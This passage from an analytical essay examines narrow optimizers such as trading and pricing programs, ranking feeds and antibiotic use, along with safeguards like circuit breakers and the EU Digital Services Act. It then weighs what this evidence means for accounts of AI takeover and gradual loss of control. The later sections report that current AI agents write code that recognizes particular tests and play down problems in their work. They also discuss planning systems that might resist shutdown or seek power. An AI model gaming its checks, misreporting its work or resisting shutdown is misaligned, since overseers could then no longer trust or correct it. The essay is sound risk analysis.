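### Inspecting the whole system

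Many narrow optimizers are small enough for one person to read completely, whereas researchers cannot yet fully explain what happens inside a large language model. The program that sold during the flash crash followed a rule that fits in a sentence, and a pricing program's table would fit on a few dozen printed pages.

Complete access to a program is useful when investigators can also recreate the environment it runs in. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had every number in each pricing program and a simulated market to run it in, so they could calculate the best possible response and test the programs against unfamiliar rivals. They could not have worked out how high prices would settle from those numbers alone, because that depended on how the two programs interacted.

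Inspecting every part of a system may not reveal how it works. Thompson had all 1,800 bits of his evolved circuit but could not explain exactly how it worked, because it relied on physical effects that were not recorded in the bits.

Users are the most important part of a feed's environment, and the feed's owner cannot inspect them directly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a platform's ranking algorithm often has hundreds of terms beyond its basic engagement predictions. Engineers can look up every weight, but they have no agreed way to estimate how each one affects whether people keep using the platform. Estimates from ordinary usage data are biased, and experiments can test only a few of the possible combinations of weights.

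## Limits imposed from outside the system

People can limit what a program does even if they cannot correct its objective or predict everything it will do. For example, a fuse contains no information about fires, but it melts and breaks the circuit when the current gets too high, which is a common cause of electrical fires.

An outside limit can restrict a system's inputs, outputs, speed or reach. The program that kept selling through the 2010 flash crash had no way to measure whether any buyers were left. Its owner could have stopped it from counting its own sales as market volume, set a minimum price, capped its sales per minute, or spread the sale over several days. With a cap of 1,000 contracts a minute, it would have sold 13,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes instead of about 35,000, however high volume rose. The cap would have worked without giving the program any more information,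 but someone would have had to realize beforehand that selling too fast was the danger.

### How market safeguards work

| Safeguard | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All US shares and share options stop trading, for 15 minutes at the first two levels and for the rest of the day at the third |
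| US price bands for single stocks | A stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | That stock pauses for five minutes |
| US Market Access Rule | An order breaks a limit that the broker set in advance | The broker's system blocks the order |
| European kill function | Someone at the firm decides there is an emergency | The firm cancels any or all of its waiting orders |
| South Korean "sidecar" | Futures on the KOSPI 200 index stay down by at least 5% for a minute | Program trading stops for five minutes |

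US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far, in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges with advisers from large trading firms, a computer now checks the S&P 500 every second and alerts all the exchanges when the index crosses a threshold. The first two thresholds do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

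Price bands, which the exchanges call limit up-limit down, replaced a simpler pause for single stocks in 2013. As Moise and Flaherty (2017) explain in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, the system averages a stock's trades over the past five minutes and forbids trades more than a certain percentage away from that average. The limit is 5% for most large stocks, so a stock averaging $40 can trade between $38 and $42. If sellers are offering it at $38 and nobody will pay that much, the sellers have 15 seconds to find buyers or cancel their offers. Otherwise the stock pauses for five minutes and reopens with an auction. Under this rule, Accenture's fall from $39.98 to one cent in 2010 would have stopped at about $38.

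Moise and Flaherty found that prices tended to return to the earlier band after a pause, which suggests that many pauses interrupted a brief shortage of buyers or sellers rather than a real change in value. But the bands did not reduce the number of cancelled trades, a rough measure of obvious errors, compared with the simpler pauses they replaced.

### Checks inside the trading firm

The SEC's 2010 Market Access Rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, and to block any that would exceed the broker's own financial limits or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The rule already applied when Knight Capital's router ran out of control in 2012. Knight had reviewed its controls, but the SEC (2013) found that it had mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.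 Knight lost $460 million in the incident and paid a $12 million penalty.

European rules that took effect in January 2018 are more specific about what a firm must build. Besides the kill function, a firm needs a counter that disables a trading strategy after a set number of automatic repetitions, until a staff member turns it back on. The firm must test each program away from the live market, then release it under preset limits on prices, order sizes and the number of exchanges it can reach. Every year it must check that its systems can handle twice the busiest message traffic of the past six months. The repetition counter is well suited to a fault like Knight's, in which the router was sending orders for trades it had already completed.

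A mistake in London on 2 May 2022 tested rules of this kind, which Britain had kept after leaving the European Union. A Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order, and share prices across Europe dropped briefly. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. They found that no control would have rejected the whole order, and that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. The algorithm was supposed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to cancel the order when less than 1% of what the algorithm received had been sold.

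### The halts of August 2015

US share prices dropped sharply on the morning of 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in Asia. There were 1,278 trading halts, according to the InvestmentNews article *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Exchange-traded products are mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's. The other 80% of them had no halts.

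Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns, but they need to be able to trade both. That morning many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, and then trading in the funds kept halting, so arbitrage became risky when it was most needed to correct prices. The SEC's staff also found that narrow limits on reopening prices at one exchange, NYSE Arca, slowed the funds' recovery, as Financial Advisor reports in *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*. The staff thought these limits might also have caused further delays by keeping prices from adjusting faster.

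The halts did not start the trouble. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute them to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of waiting orders. SEC staff reported, in a research note reprinted in part in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, that the number of shares on offer near the current price was more than 70% below normal in the largest companies and more than 90% below in exchange-traded products. The price of a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, although all Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on time. The halts most likely made the mispricing last longer in some funds.

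The market-wide breaker, which would have halted all trading at once, never triggered. The largest S&P 500 fund was down 7.8% by 9:35, but the official index fell only 5.2%, because it used Friday's closing price for each New York stock that had not yet opened. A safeguard can be as narrow as the programs it restrains, and this one relied on an index that became inaccurate when the market was under stress.

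### March 2020 and the Korean halts

The market-wide circuit breaker for US stocks halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On 16 March the S&P 500 was down 7% one second after the market opened. All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading each time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The halts reached the futures market less reliably. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange learned of them on a conference call and stopped its contracts by hand. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during the delays.

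The MWCB Working Group concludes that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence is that prices jumped around less from second to second after trading resumed. But the group had no similar days without a halt for comparison, and its members run the breakers or trade under them. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* made a more careful statistical comparison. It found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after the market reopened, but that people also bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning before the halts, and told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that it would probably have been fine without them.

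South Korea has used its circuit breakers far more often. They stop trading for 20 minutes after a fall of 8% and again after 15%, and close the market for the day after 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). On 6 November 2026 the exchange used its breaker for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). That halt came about three minutes after the market opened, and the exchange had to suspend program trading soon after trading resumed, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). It suspended program trading again on 23 November, for the second session in a row, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

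The sidecar is unusual because it stops only the programs, leaving human traders free to buy. That makes it the closest thing to a direct limit on narrow optimizers, but its use in 2026 is weak evidence of how well it works. The index fell 32%, from about 6,212 during the halt of 28 July to 4,211 on 23 November. Investors were reconsidering what chip companies were worth, which no pause in trading can or should prevent.

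### Where to set the threshold

A tight threshold stops more errors, but it also blocks more trades that both sides want. US exchanges have set thresholds both too tight and too loose. In October 1997, a 4.54% fall in the Dow halted trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, prices fell further and a second breaker closed the market for the day. SEC staff saw little evidence that buyers had been running out, and noted that the index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 10%. In the flash crash of 2010, the Dow fell about 9% without triggering a halt, and in 2012 the exchanges lowered the threshold to 7%.

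A trading halt also removes liquidity by keeping out buyers who might have ended the fall. In 2010, a five-second halt was enough for buyers to return to the futures market. A longer halt gives people more time to check the news, but it also traps anyone who needs cash to cover losses elsewhere. People who expect to be trapped may sell before the halt, and if enough of them do, their selling pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the breaker, which economists call the magnet effect.

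*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with a circuit breaker and an identical one without. In the model, as a halt approaches, investors become less willing to hold shares they may soon be unable to sell. The price has to drop further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer, so volatility rises faster and faster near the threshold. The researchers found the same pattern in US futures trades from 2013 to 2020.

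China's experience fits the model. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the market and closed it for the day after a 7% move, which left very little room between the two thresholds. The breaker triggered on two of its first four trading days, and the government abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustment.

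*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* reaches the opposite conclusion, using data from 3,271 halts on two European exchanges. Trading slowed as prices approached the trigger, and falling prices began to recover. This happened whether or not the exchange had told traders where the trigger was. Traders can't rush to beat a trigger if they don't know where it is, so if fear of the halt had been driving sales, there should have been more of a rush where the trigger was public.

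The US evidence is harder to interpret. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold in March 2020. But prices get near the threshold only on days when they fall unusually fast, so the same pattern could appear without a circuit breaker. The futures data have a similar weakness, since large falls make prices volatile anyway. The MWCB Working Group denies that there was a magnet effect, partly because the index kept falling after the halts, but this argument is weak because the theory is about what traders do before a halt.

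These findings are compatible if the effect depends on how much traders stand to lose by waiting. The European halts applied to single stocks and lasted minutes, while Chinese investors faced losing the rest of the trading day. Chen recommends setting wider thresholds for markets that normally swing more, and checking for signs of disorderly trading other than price. By that standard, South Korea's 8% threshold looks tight for a year like 2026, since it triggered ten halts in about ten months. The S&P 500 has fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962.

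### Three conditions

Market halts have worked best when someone could measure a danger sign in time to act, there was a safe state to fall back to, and an authority could stop everyone at once.

The first condition failed in August 2015, when the official index lagged behind the market. The second condition usually holds for shares, because most investors can wait 15 minutes. But halting trading in a fund is much less safe when the shares it owns are still trading. The third condition matters because a partial halt can push selling into whatever remains open, or cut the links that keep related prices consistent. A firm with a runaway program has an easier problem, because it only has to stop its own trading.

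### Feeds and the Digital Services Act

Recommender systems do badly on the first condition. A feed that makes its users slightly more hostile each month produces no signal as clear as a 7% fall in an index. Changes in ranking rarely shift well-being or polarization by more than 0.05 standard deviations, and a study needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. The company has usually changed the feed by the time the result is available.

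The European Union's Digital Services Act therefore regulates how companies look for harm, instead of waiting for an alarm. Its strictest rules cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

- Each year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks, a platform must assess what its design could do to matters such as elections, children and mental health. It must then reduce the risks it finds.
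- Independent auditors, whom the platform pays, check its compliance every year.
- Researchers approved by national regulators can request internal data, under rules that took effect in October 2025. The results of product tests are among the data they may ask for.
- Users must have at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict their interests.

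The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these could harm users, including children, and had disregarded warning signs such as how long children used the app at night. It suggested phasing out endless scrolling, introducing effective breaks and changing the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. The Commission had opened the investigation in February 2024 and took almost two years to reach this preliminary view, much longer than the one second the US circuit breaker took on 16 March 2020.

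The Commission has acted much faster when the warning sign and the remedy were clearer. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission demanded the risk assessment that TikTok should have completed before the launch, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and later promised not to bring them back anywhere in the EU. Nobody had measured any harm to users, but the Commission could easily verify that the assessment was missing, and TikTok could go back to offering the app without rewards.

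A safe feed is much harder to define. TikTok's option without profiling shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide, so it can still favour whatever attracts the most attention. Chronological feeds raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources in the 2020 experiment on Facebook. Users also have to find the option and stay with it. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let people keep a feed without profiling as their default, because its apps kept switching them back.

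The Act does better on the third condition. It binds all the largest platforms, so if the Commission enforces the rules evenly, a company that gives up an addictive feature need not fear that its biggest rivals will keep theirs. But evidence is lacking that the Act has improved users' health or reduced hostility. Its clearest effects so far are on what companies offer and disclose. Civil society groups that reviewed the first published risk assessments in 2025 complained that the companies wrote mostly about harmful posts and too little about the design of their own platforms.

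### Antibiotic stewardship

Antibiotic stewardship applies the same approach to bacteria. Doctors can limit how often bacteria are exposed to a drug, though they cannot change what natural selection favours while the drug is present. A hospital may require a specialist's approval for certain antibiotics or review each prescription after two or three days.

These programmes seem to work within hospitals. David Baur and colleagues combined 32 studies in 2017 and found that stewardship was associated with 51% less infection and colonization by multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria and 37% less by meticillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*. Most of the studies compared a hospital before and after a change, so other improvements may explain part of the difference. Programmes had more effect when hospitals also improved hygiene.

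Hospitals meet the three conditions only partly. Laboratories can measure resistance, but a standard culture takes a day or more, and a patient with sepsis may not survive that long without treatment, so withholding antibiotics is not a safe state. Doctors usually compromise by starting with a drug that kills many kinds of bacteria and switching to a narrower one when the results arrive. A hospital can restrict its own doctors, but patients arrive carrying bacteria from other hospitals and countries, and no authority can restrict antibiotic use worldwide.

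Antibiotics used to speed up growth on farms were easier to limit, because healthy chickens did not need them and a government could ban them on every farm at once. In 1995 Denmark banned avoparcin, which selects for resistance to vancomycin, an important hospital drug. Resistance in one common gut bacterium from Danish broiler chickens fell from 73% of samples in 1995 to 6% in 2000.

In pigs, however, resistance to avoparcin stayed at about 20% for several years after the ban. Farmers were still giving pigs another antibiotic, tylosin, and the genes for resistance to the two drugs were often on the same piece of DNA. Using tylosin therefore also favoured avoparcin-resistant bacteria. Resistance fell only after farmers cut back on tylosin in 1998.

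## Which accounts of AI catastrophe change

Evidence about narrow optimizers hardly bears on the best-known account of AI catastrophe, which concerns systems that could foresee a government's intervention and would act to prevent it. Bacteria, by contrast, cannot work out that a government is about to ban a farm drug, so they do nothing to prevent the ban. The evidence matters more for several other accounts, in which people lose control slowly and no system plans to take it.

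### Takeover by a planning system

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a detailed version of the takeover account. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues from six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build and afford AI systems that have advanced capability, make plans and are strategically aware.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
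3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

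Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. In Carlsmith's sense, a system plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that further its objectives. It is strategically aware if it can predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and uses such predictions in its plans.

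Carlsmith himself classifies AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a planner without strategic awareness. Applying the same definitions to other systems gives roughly this picture:

| System | Advanced capability | Planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning pricing program | No | No | No |
| News feed that predicts clicks | Doubtful | No | No |
| AlphaGo | No, because winning at Go brings little power | Yes | No |
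| Leading language-model agent of 2026 | In some tasks | Yes | Far more than the others |

Carlsmith's premises therefore do not describe narrow optimizers. Even a trading program that destroyed $2 trillion would not make the fourth premise true, because it would not have sought power. The existence of narrow systems does not count against his account either, since he expects planning systems to appear alongside many other kinds.

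Narrow systems could weaken the second premise, because companies would have less reason to build planners if narrow systems did most valuable work just as well. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and points out that tasks such as translation did not seem to require planning. The point is less persuasive in 2026 than it was in 2021, now that companies are building general agents and using them for many tasks.

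Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and all six premises together about 5%. He raised the combined figure to more than 10% in 2022. On the original figures, someone who became certain of the first premise and changed nothing else would raise their combined estimate from 5% to about 8%. Learning that pricing programs can collude should barely change the estimate.

### Strong search without an agent

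Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a pseudonymous post, argues that the danger lies in strong search itself. Its example is a language model that has no wants, keeps no memory between questions and can think for only the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that would ask fresh copies of the model for ideas, ask other copies to write code for each idea, and run that code.

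In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. If someone did run it, it might crash or order far too many paperclips. But one copy might also detect that the copies were badly coordinated and write code to fix that. Others might improve on the fix, until a large group of programs was getting better and better at acquiring paperclips. The model would have created an agent because an agent happened to be a good answer to the question, even though nobody set out to build one and the model had no motive to create one.

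One reply is that agency and optimization power are not independent. To give excellent answers to all kinds of practical questions, a system needs to predict the results of actions, as the world-model theorems suggest. It then already has most of what an agent needs, which would explain why a few lines of code can turn it into one. Veedrac grants part of this, accepting that people can more easily refrain from pursuing the wrong thing when there is no agent.

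The imagined model is also far from narrow, since it can write code and has information about shops, computers and other language models. A pricing program that chooses one of 15 prices in each of 225 states has about 10²⁶⁵ possible strategies, but they all only set prices, so no amount of searching would produce a script. The harm a strong search can do therefore depends on what its outputs can do. GenProg could delete a file of answers because its outputs were programs.

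Steven Byrnes takes nearly the opposite view in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), a post he labels preliminary brainstorming. He proposes a system that learns a detailed model of the world, perhaps from the whole internet, but has no information about its own place in it. People could ask it how someone might discover a cure for cancer, but it could not plan how its answer would affect them.

In the discussion that followed, Byrnes said that a rock does useful things no more often than chance, bacteria hit on useful changes by chance that then become common, and a person can do the useful thing the first time by foreseeing the result. He argued that only this foresight, applied to the real world, is unusually dangerous. A program that seized a power grid to avoid being switched off would need to take a long series of correct steps, which a process without foresight would almost never do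 by luck.

One reader answered that natural selection has no information about itself either, yet it behaves in some ways as if it were preserving itself and acquiring resources. Another pointed out that prediction projects whose answers happen to keep them running will outlast the rest, even if nothing notices that the answers have this effect.

Byrnes then asked for an example of a global catastrophe that such a system could cause. A reader answered with a story about a program that tries to fill computer memory with zeros. By chance, it finds a security flaw that gives it more memory to fill, and then finds the network, where flooding other computers with requests brings back more zeros. Eventually it generates enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The reader admitted that the story involved a lot of luck.

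How much luck a blind search needs depends on whether each step raises the score by itself. Suppose a harmful plan has four steps, and at each step the search has a one in 1,000 chance of trying the right one. The search needs about a trillion attempts (1,000⁴) if only the finished plan raises the score, but about 4,000 if every step does and the search keeps what works. In the story, the security flaw and the flooding both add zeros, but it is hard to see why the steps towards deadly radiation would.

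Byrnes is therefore right about long plans whose benefits come only at the end, which probably include most plans for seizing power. He also thinks blind processes are much easier to keep under control, which was true of Thompson's circuits but not of resistant bacteria.

### Getting what people measure

Narrow optimizers make parts of other accounts of catastrophe more believable, namely those that do not begin with a plan to take over. Of these, *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is closest to the evidence. It starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure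 whether he decided well.

Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. Companies raise profits and police forces lower reported crime, but over time these numbers become worse measures of whether customers and citizens get what they need. At first, people notice and correct the measures. As the systems become more complicated, people also have to find the corrections by trial and error, using another measurable goal. Human reasoning ends up with little influence over society's direction, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

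Twitter's ranking and the hospital algorithm are good evidence for the early steps. The step where people lose the ability to correct the measures is doubtful, because researchers could still find a better label for the hospital algorithm and Facebook could still stop rewarding angry reactions.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) reads this part of Christiano's account as a story about special-purpose AI and questions whether it is likely enough to worry about. That doubt is reasonable as long as someone outside the system can take a second, independent measurement, but less so if AI systems also supply the second measurement and advice on how to respond to it.

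The other half of Christiano's account is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well in order to get it. Such a system would need a detailed understanding of the world, so narrow optimizers are not evidence that one will appear.

### Competition that no single system drives

The AI researcher Andrew Critch looks for the cause of catastrophe in competition. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) compares this competition to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch thinks some processes could similarly lead to catastrophe no matter who carries out each step.

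In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that refuse fall behind. The most automated ones begin to trade mainly with each other, too fast for regulators to follow, while people enjoy cheap goods and find it hard to point to any harm. Eventually these companies no longer need human workers or customers, and they use up land, water and oxygen that people need to survive. Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of falling behind. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards faster production.

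The New Mexico ruling and Meta's settlement support the idea that competition can keep a harmful objective in use. No comparable evidence supports the end of the story, where governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. Stock exchanges can already halt trading by all competitors at once. The software in the story can also use language and make plans, so it is not narrow.

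Critch's account changes what counts as a remedy. Correcting or shutting down one company's system may achieve little if another company takes its place. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure between companies as well as align each system.

### Slow loss of control

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The paper's example is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, surveillance, job losses and insecure devices. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response. Regional conflicts then grow into wars.

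Narrow optimizers could cause some of the smaller harms, including market instability and divisive feeds. The claim that society could not recover needs the most support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier collapses did not end humanity, and answers that the modern world is much more interconnected. She gives the example of COVID-19, a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but most economies and supply chains recovered from it.

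*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that may involve no collapse. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and because none of them can run without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour. If AI did that work, companies and governments would have less reason to keep people educated, healthy and content. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their taxpayers and can ignore them more easily. Companies that grew rich from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

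This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The flash crash was a small example, since most of the programs worked as intended. But Kulveit and colleagues see the main danger in AI that can replace people at almost any mental task, rather than in narrow systems. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, people moved on to other work. AI that could do almost any mental task would leave them no other work to move to.

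A government could try to break the chain by redistributing income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simplified version in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford basic needs, and concludes that meeting those needs is much of the remedy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would make people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. This worry is serious but unproven. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues' account is weakest in assuming that votes would lose their influence once a state needed neither taxes nor soldiers from its citizens.

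Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people would interpret what was happening to them, organize and resist, and the path could branch or reverse. The objection is overstated, because Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether people would notice and coordinate. But neither paper estimates how strong the resistance would have to be.

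For example, suppose that new harms add 2 points a year to a society's fragility, that repairs remove 20% of the total each year, and that the society collapses at 15. Fragility rises towards 10 but no higher, because at that level repairs remove as much as the harms add. If the repair rate then fell to 10%, fragility would pass 15 within seven years.

The accumulative account therefore depends on harms that damage the means of repair, such as courts, science and public trust. Feeds could conceivably do this, but experiments so far have found only small effects on users, and feeds have also provoked thousands of lawsuits and a major European law. Resistance is not always reassuring, though, because Jedlička expects that conflict over AI, or even over its expected arrival, could cause some of the worst disruption.

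### Narrow tools in malicious hands

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in Transformer, argues that someone who intends to cause mass harm may need only a system that is very good in one dangerous field, such as biology or hacking. It accepts that the risk of losing control of AI does depend on general intelligence.

This is plausible, but it does not show that narrow systems are dangerous by themselves. The person supplies the goal, the plan and the foresight that the tool lacks, and can adapt when others try to stop the attack. Many such tools do not optimize anything when used, because they only answer questions or make predictions. Giving the tool a better objective would not help, since it would be doing what its user wanted. The relevant defences limit who can get the tool and what they can do with its results.

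### Whether blindness puts a ceiling on harm

The strongest reason to worry less about narrow optimizers is that they cannot foresee countermeasures. Carlsmith argues that a system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and will not try to keep that power when people intervene. If so, it is hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity.

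The first part of this argument offers less comfort than it seems to. Existing power can be considerable if a company has connected the system to 2 billion people or to a large trading account. How much protection the second part gives depends on delay. For a system that does harm at a steady rate:

total harm = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to find the cause + time to stop it)

A system with foresight might lengthen all three periods on purpose, by hiding or by resisting. Without any foresight, they can still be long, or the rate can be very high:

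| Exception | How harm becomes large | Example | What can still limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A short delay is expensive | Knight's router lost about $10 million a minute | Automatic limits that act equally fast |
| Slow accumulation | People take years to notice or to agree on the cause | News feeds, if many small effects add up | Long studies that measure more than use of the product |
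| Dependence | People find the cause but cannot afford to stop | Hospitals that rely on antibiotics | Substitutes, and practice at working without the system |
| Replication | The rate itself keeps growing | Resistant bacteria | Barriers to spread |

People who depend on a system can protect it as well as it could protect itself by planning. A company defends the feed that earns its revenue, and a hospital cannot give up antibiotics while it waits for new ones. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said he thinks the most likely dangers arise in a world where very few people understand the most important domains. People in such a world might see that an automated system was failing but have nobody who could take over its work.

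Replication is the most serious exception. If the rate of harm doubles every day, ten days of delay make it about 1,000 times higher. Carlsmith notes that pathogens and computer viruses resemble power-seeking AI more closely than a nuclear leak does, although they lack its agency and intelligence. One software update can block every copy of a computer virus that only copies itself exactly, which makes it easier to defeat than bacteria, which vary as they multiply. The ceiling argument would be weakest for software that spread and mutated on ordinary computers, as Ofria's organisms did inside their test system.

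The argument therefore gives some reason to doubt that a narrow optimizer could cause human extinction or permanent loss of control without help, but it is a poor reason to expect only small harms. Resistant bacteria benefit from both replication and dependence, and they kill about a million people a year without coming close to causing either outcome.

### General models inside narrow loops

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are general agents, and they share some faults with narrow optimizers. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that recognizes particular tests or playing down problems in their work. The narrow optimizer GenProg also cheated on its tests, but it had no information about who had written them. A general agent can predict who will check its work and how, so the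 ceiling argument is much less reassuring for general agents. Narrow optimizers are therefore an additional threat, while takeover by general systems remains the main one.

A company can also combine the two kinds of system by putting a general model inside a loop that trades, sets prices or ranks posts. The IMF has warned about AI trading, and Kasirzadeh imagines agents inside recommender systems that steadily pressure each user and adapt to the user's responses. These are predictions, and there is little direct evidence yet about how such loops behave outside simulations.

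Some of the changes would be improvements. In the European Central Bank's simulation, the Q-learning programs abandoned a healthy fund, but the language models did not. An owner can also give a language model instructions and read its reasoning.

But the process that chooses the model's instructions may still select for profit alone. Suppose a retailer tests 200 versions of the instructions for its pricing model and keeps the most profitable one. Five versions make the model reluctant to undercut rivals, perhaps because they mention long-term stability. If that reluctance keeps prices high, the retailer will probably choose one of the five. None of them mentions collusion, and the model's written reasoning looks like ordinary business advice. The retailer would have found the same kind of strategy as the Q-learning programs, after 200 tests instead of 850,000 rounds of learning.

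The model's foresight matters most if the company also trains it on the loop's score. A ranker that could plan a month of posts to gain clicks might also predict how users would react to an attempt to change the feed. Under Carlsmith's definition, a planner can consist of many interacting parts that do not plan individually, so testing only the language model for safety could miss what the whole loop does.

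Such a loop would also start with power that a system in the takeover account has to acquire. A trading loop controls money, and a ranking loop controls what a great many people see. If a general model with a bad objective were running inside one of these loops, the owners might hesitate to switch it off for the same reasons they now hesitate to switch off a feed.
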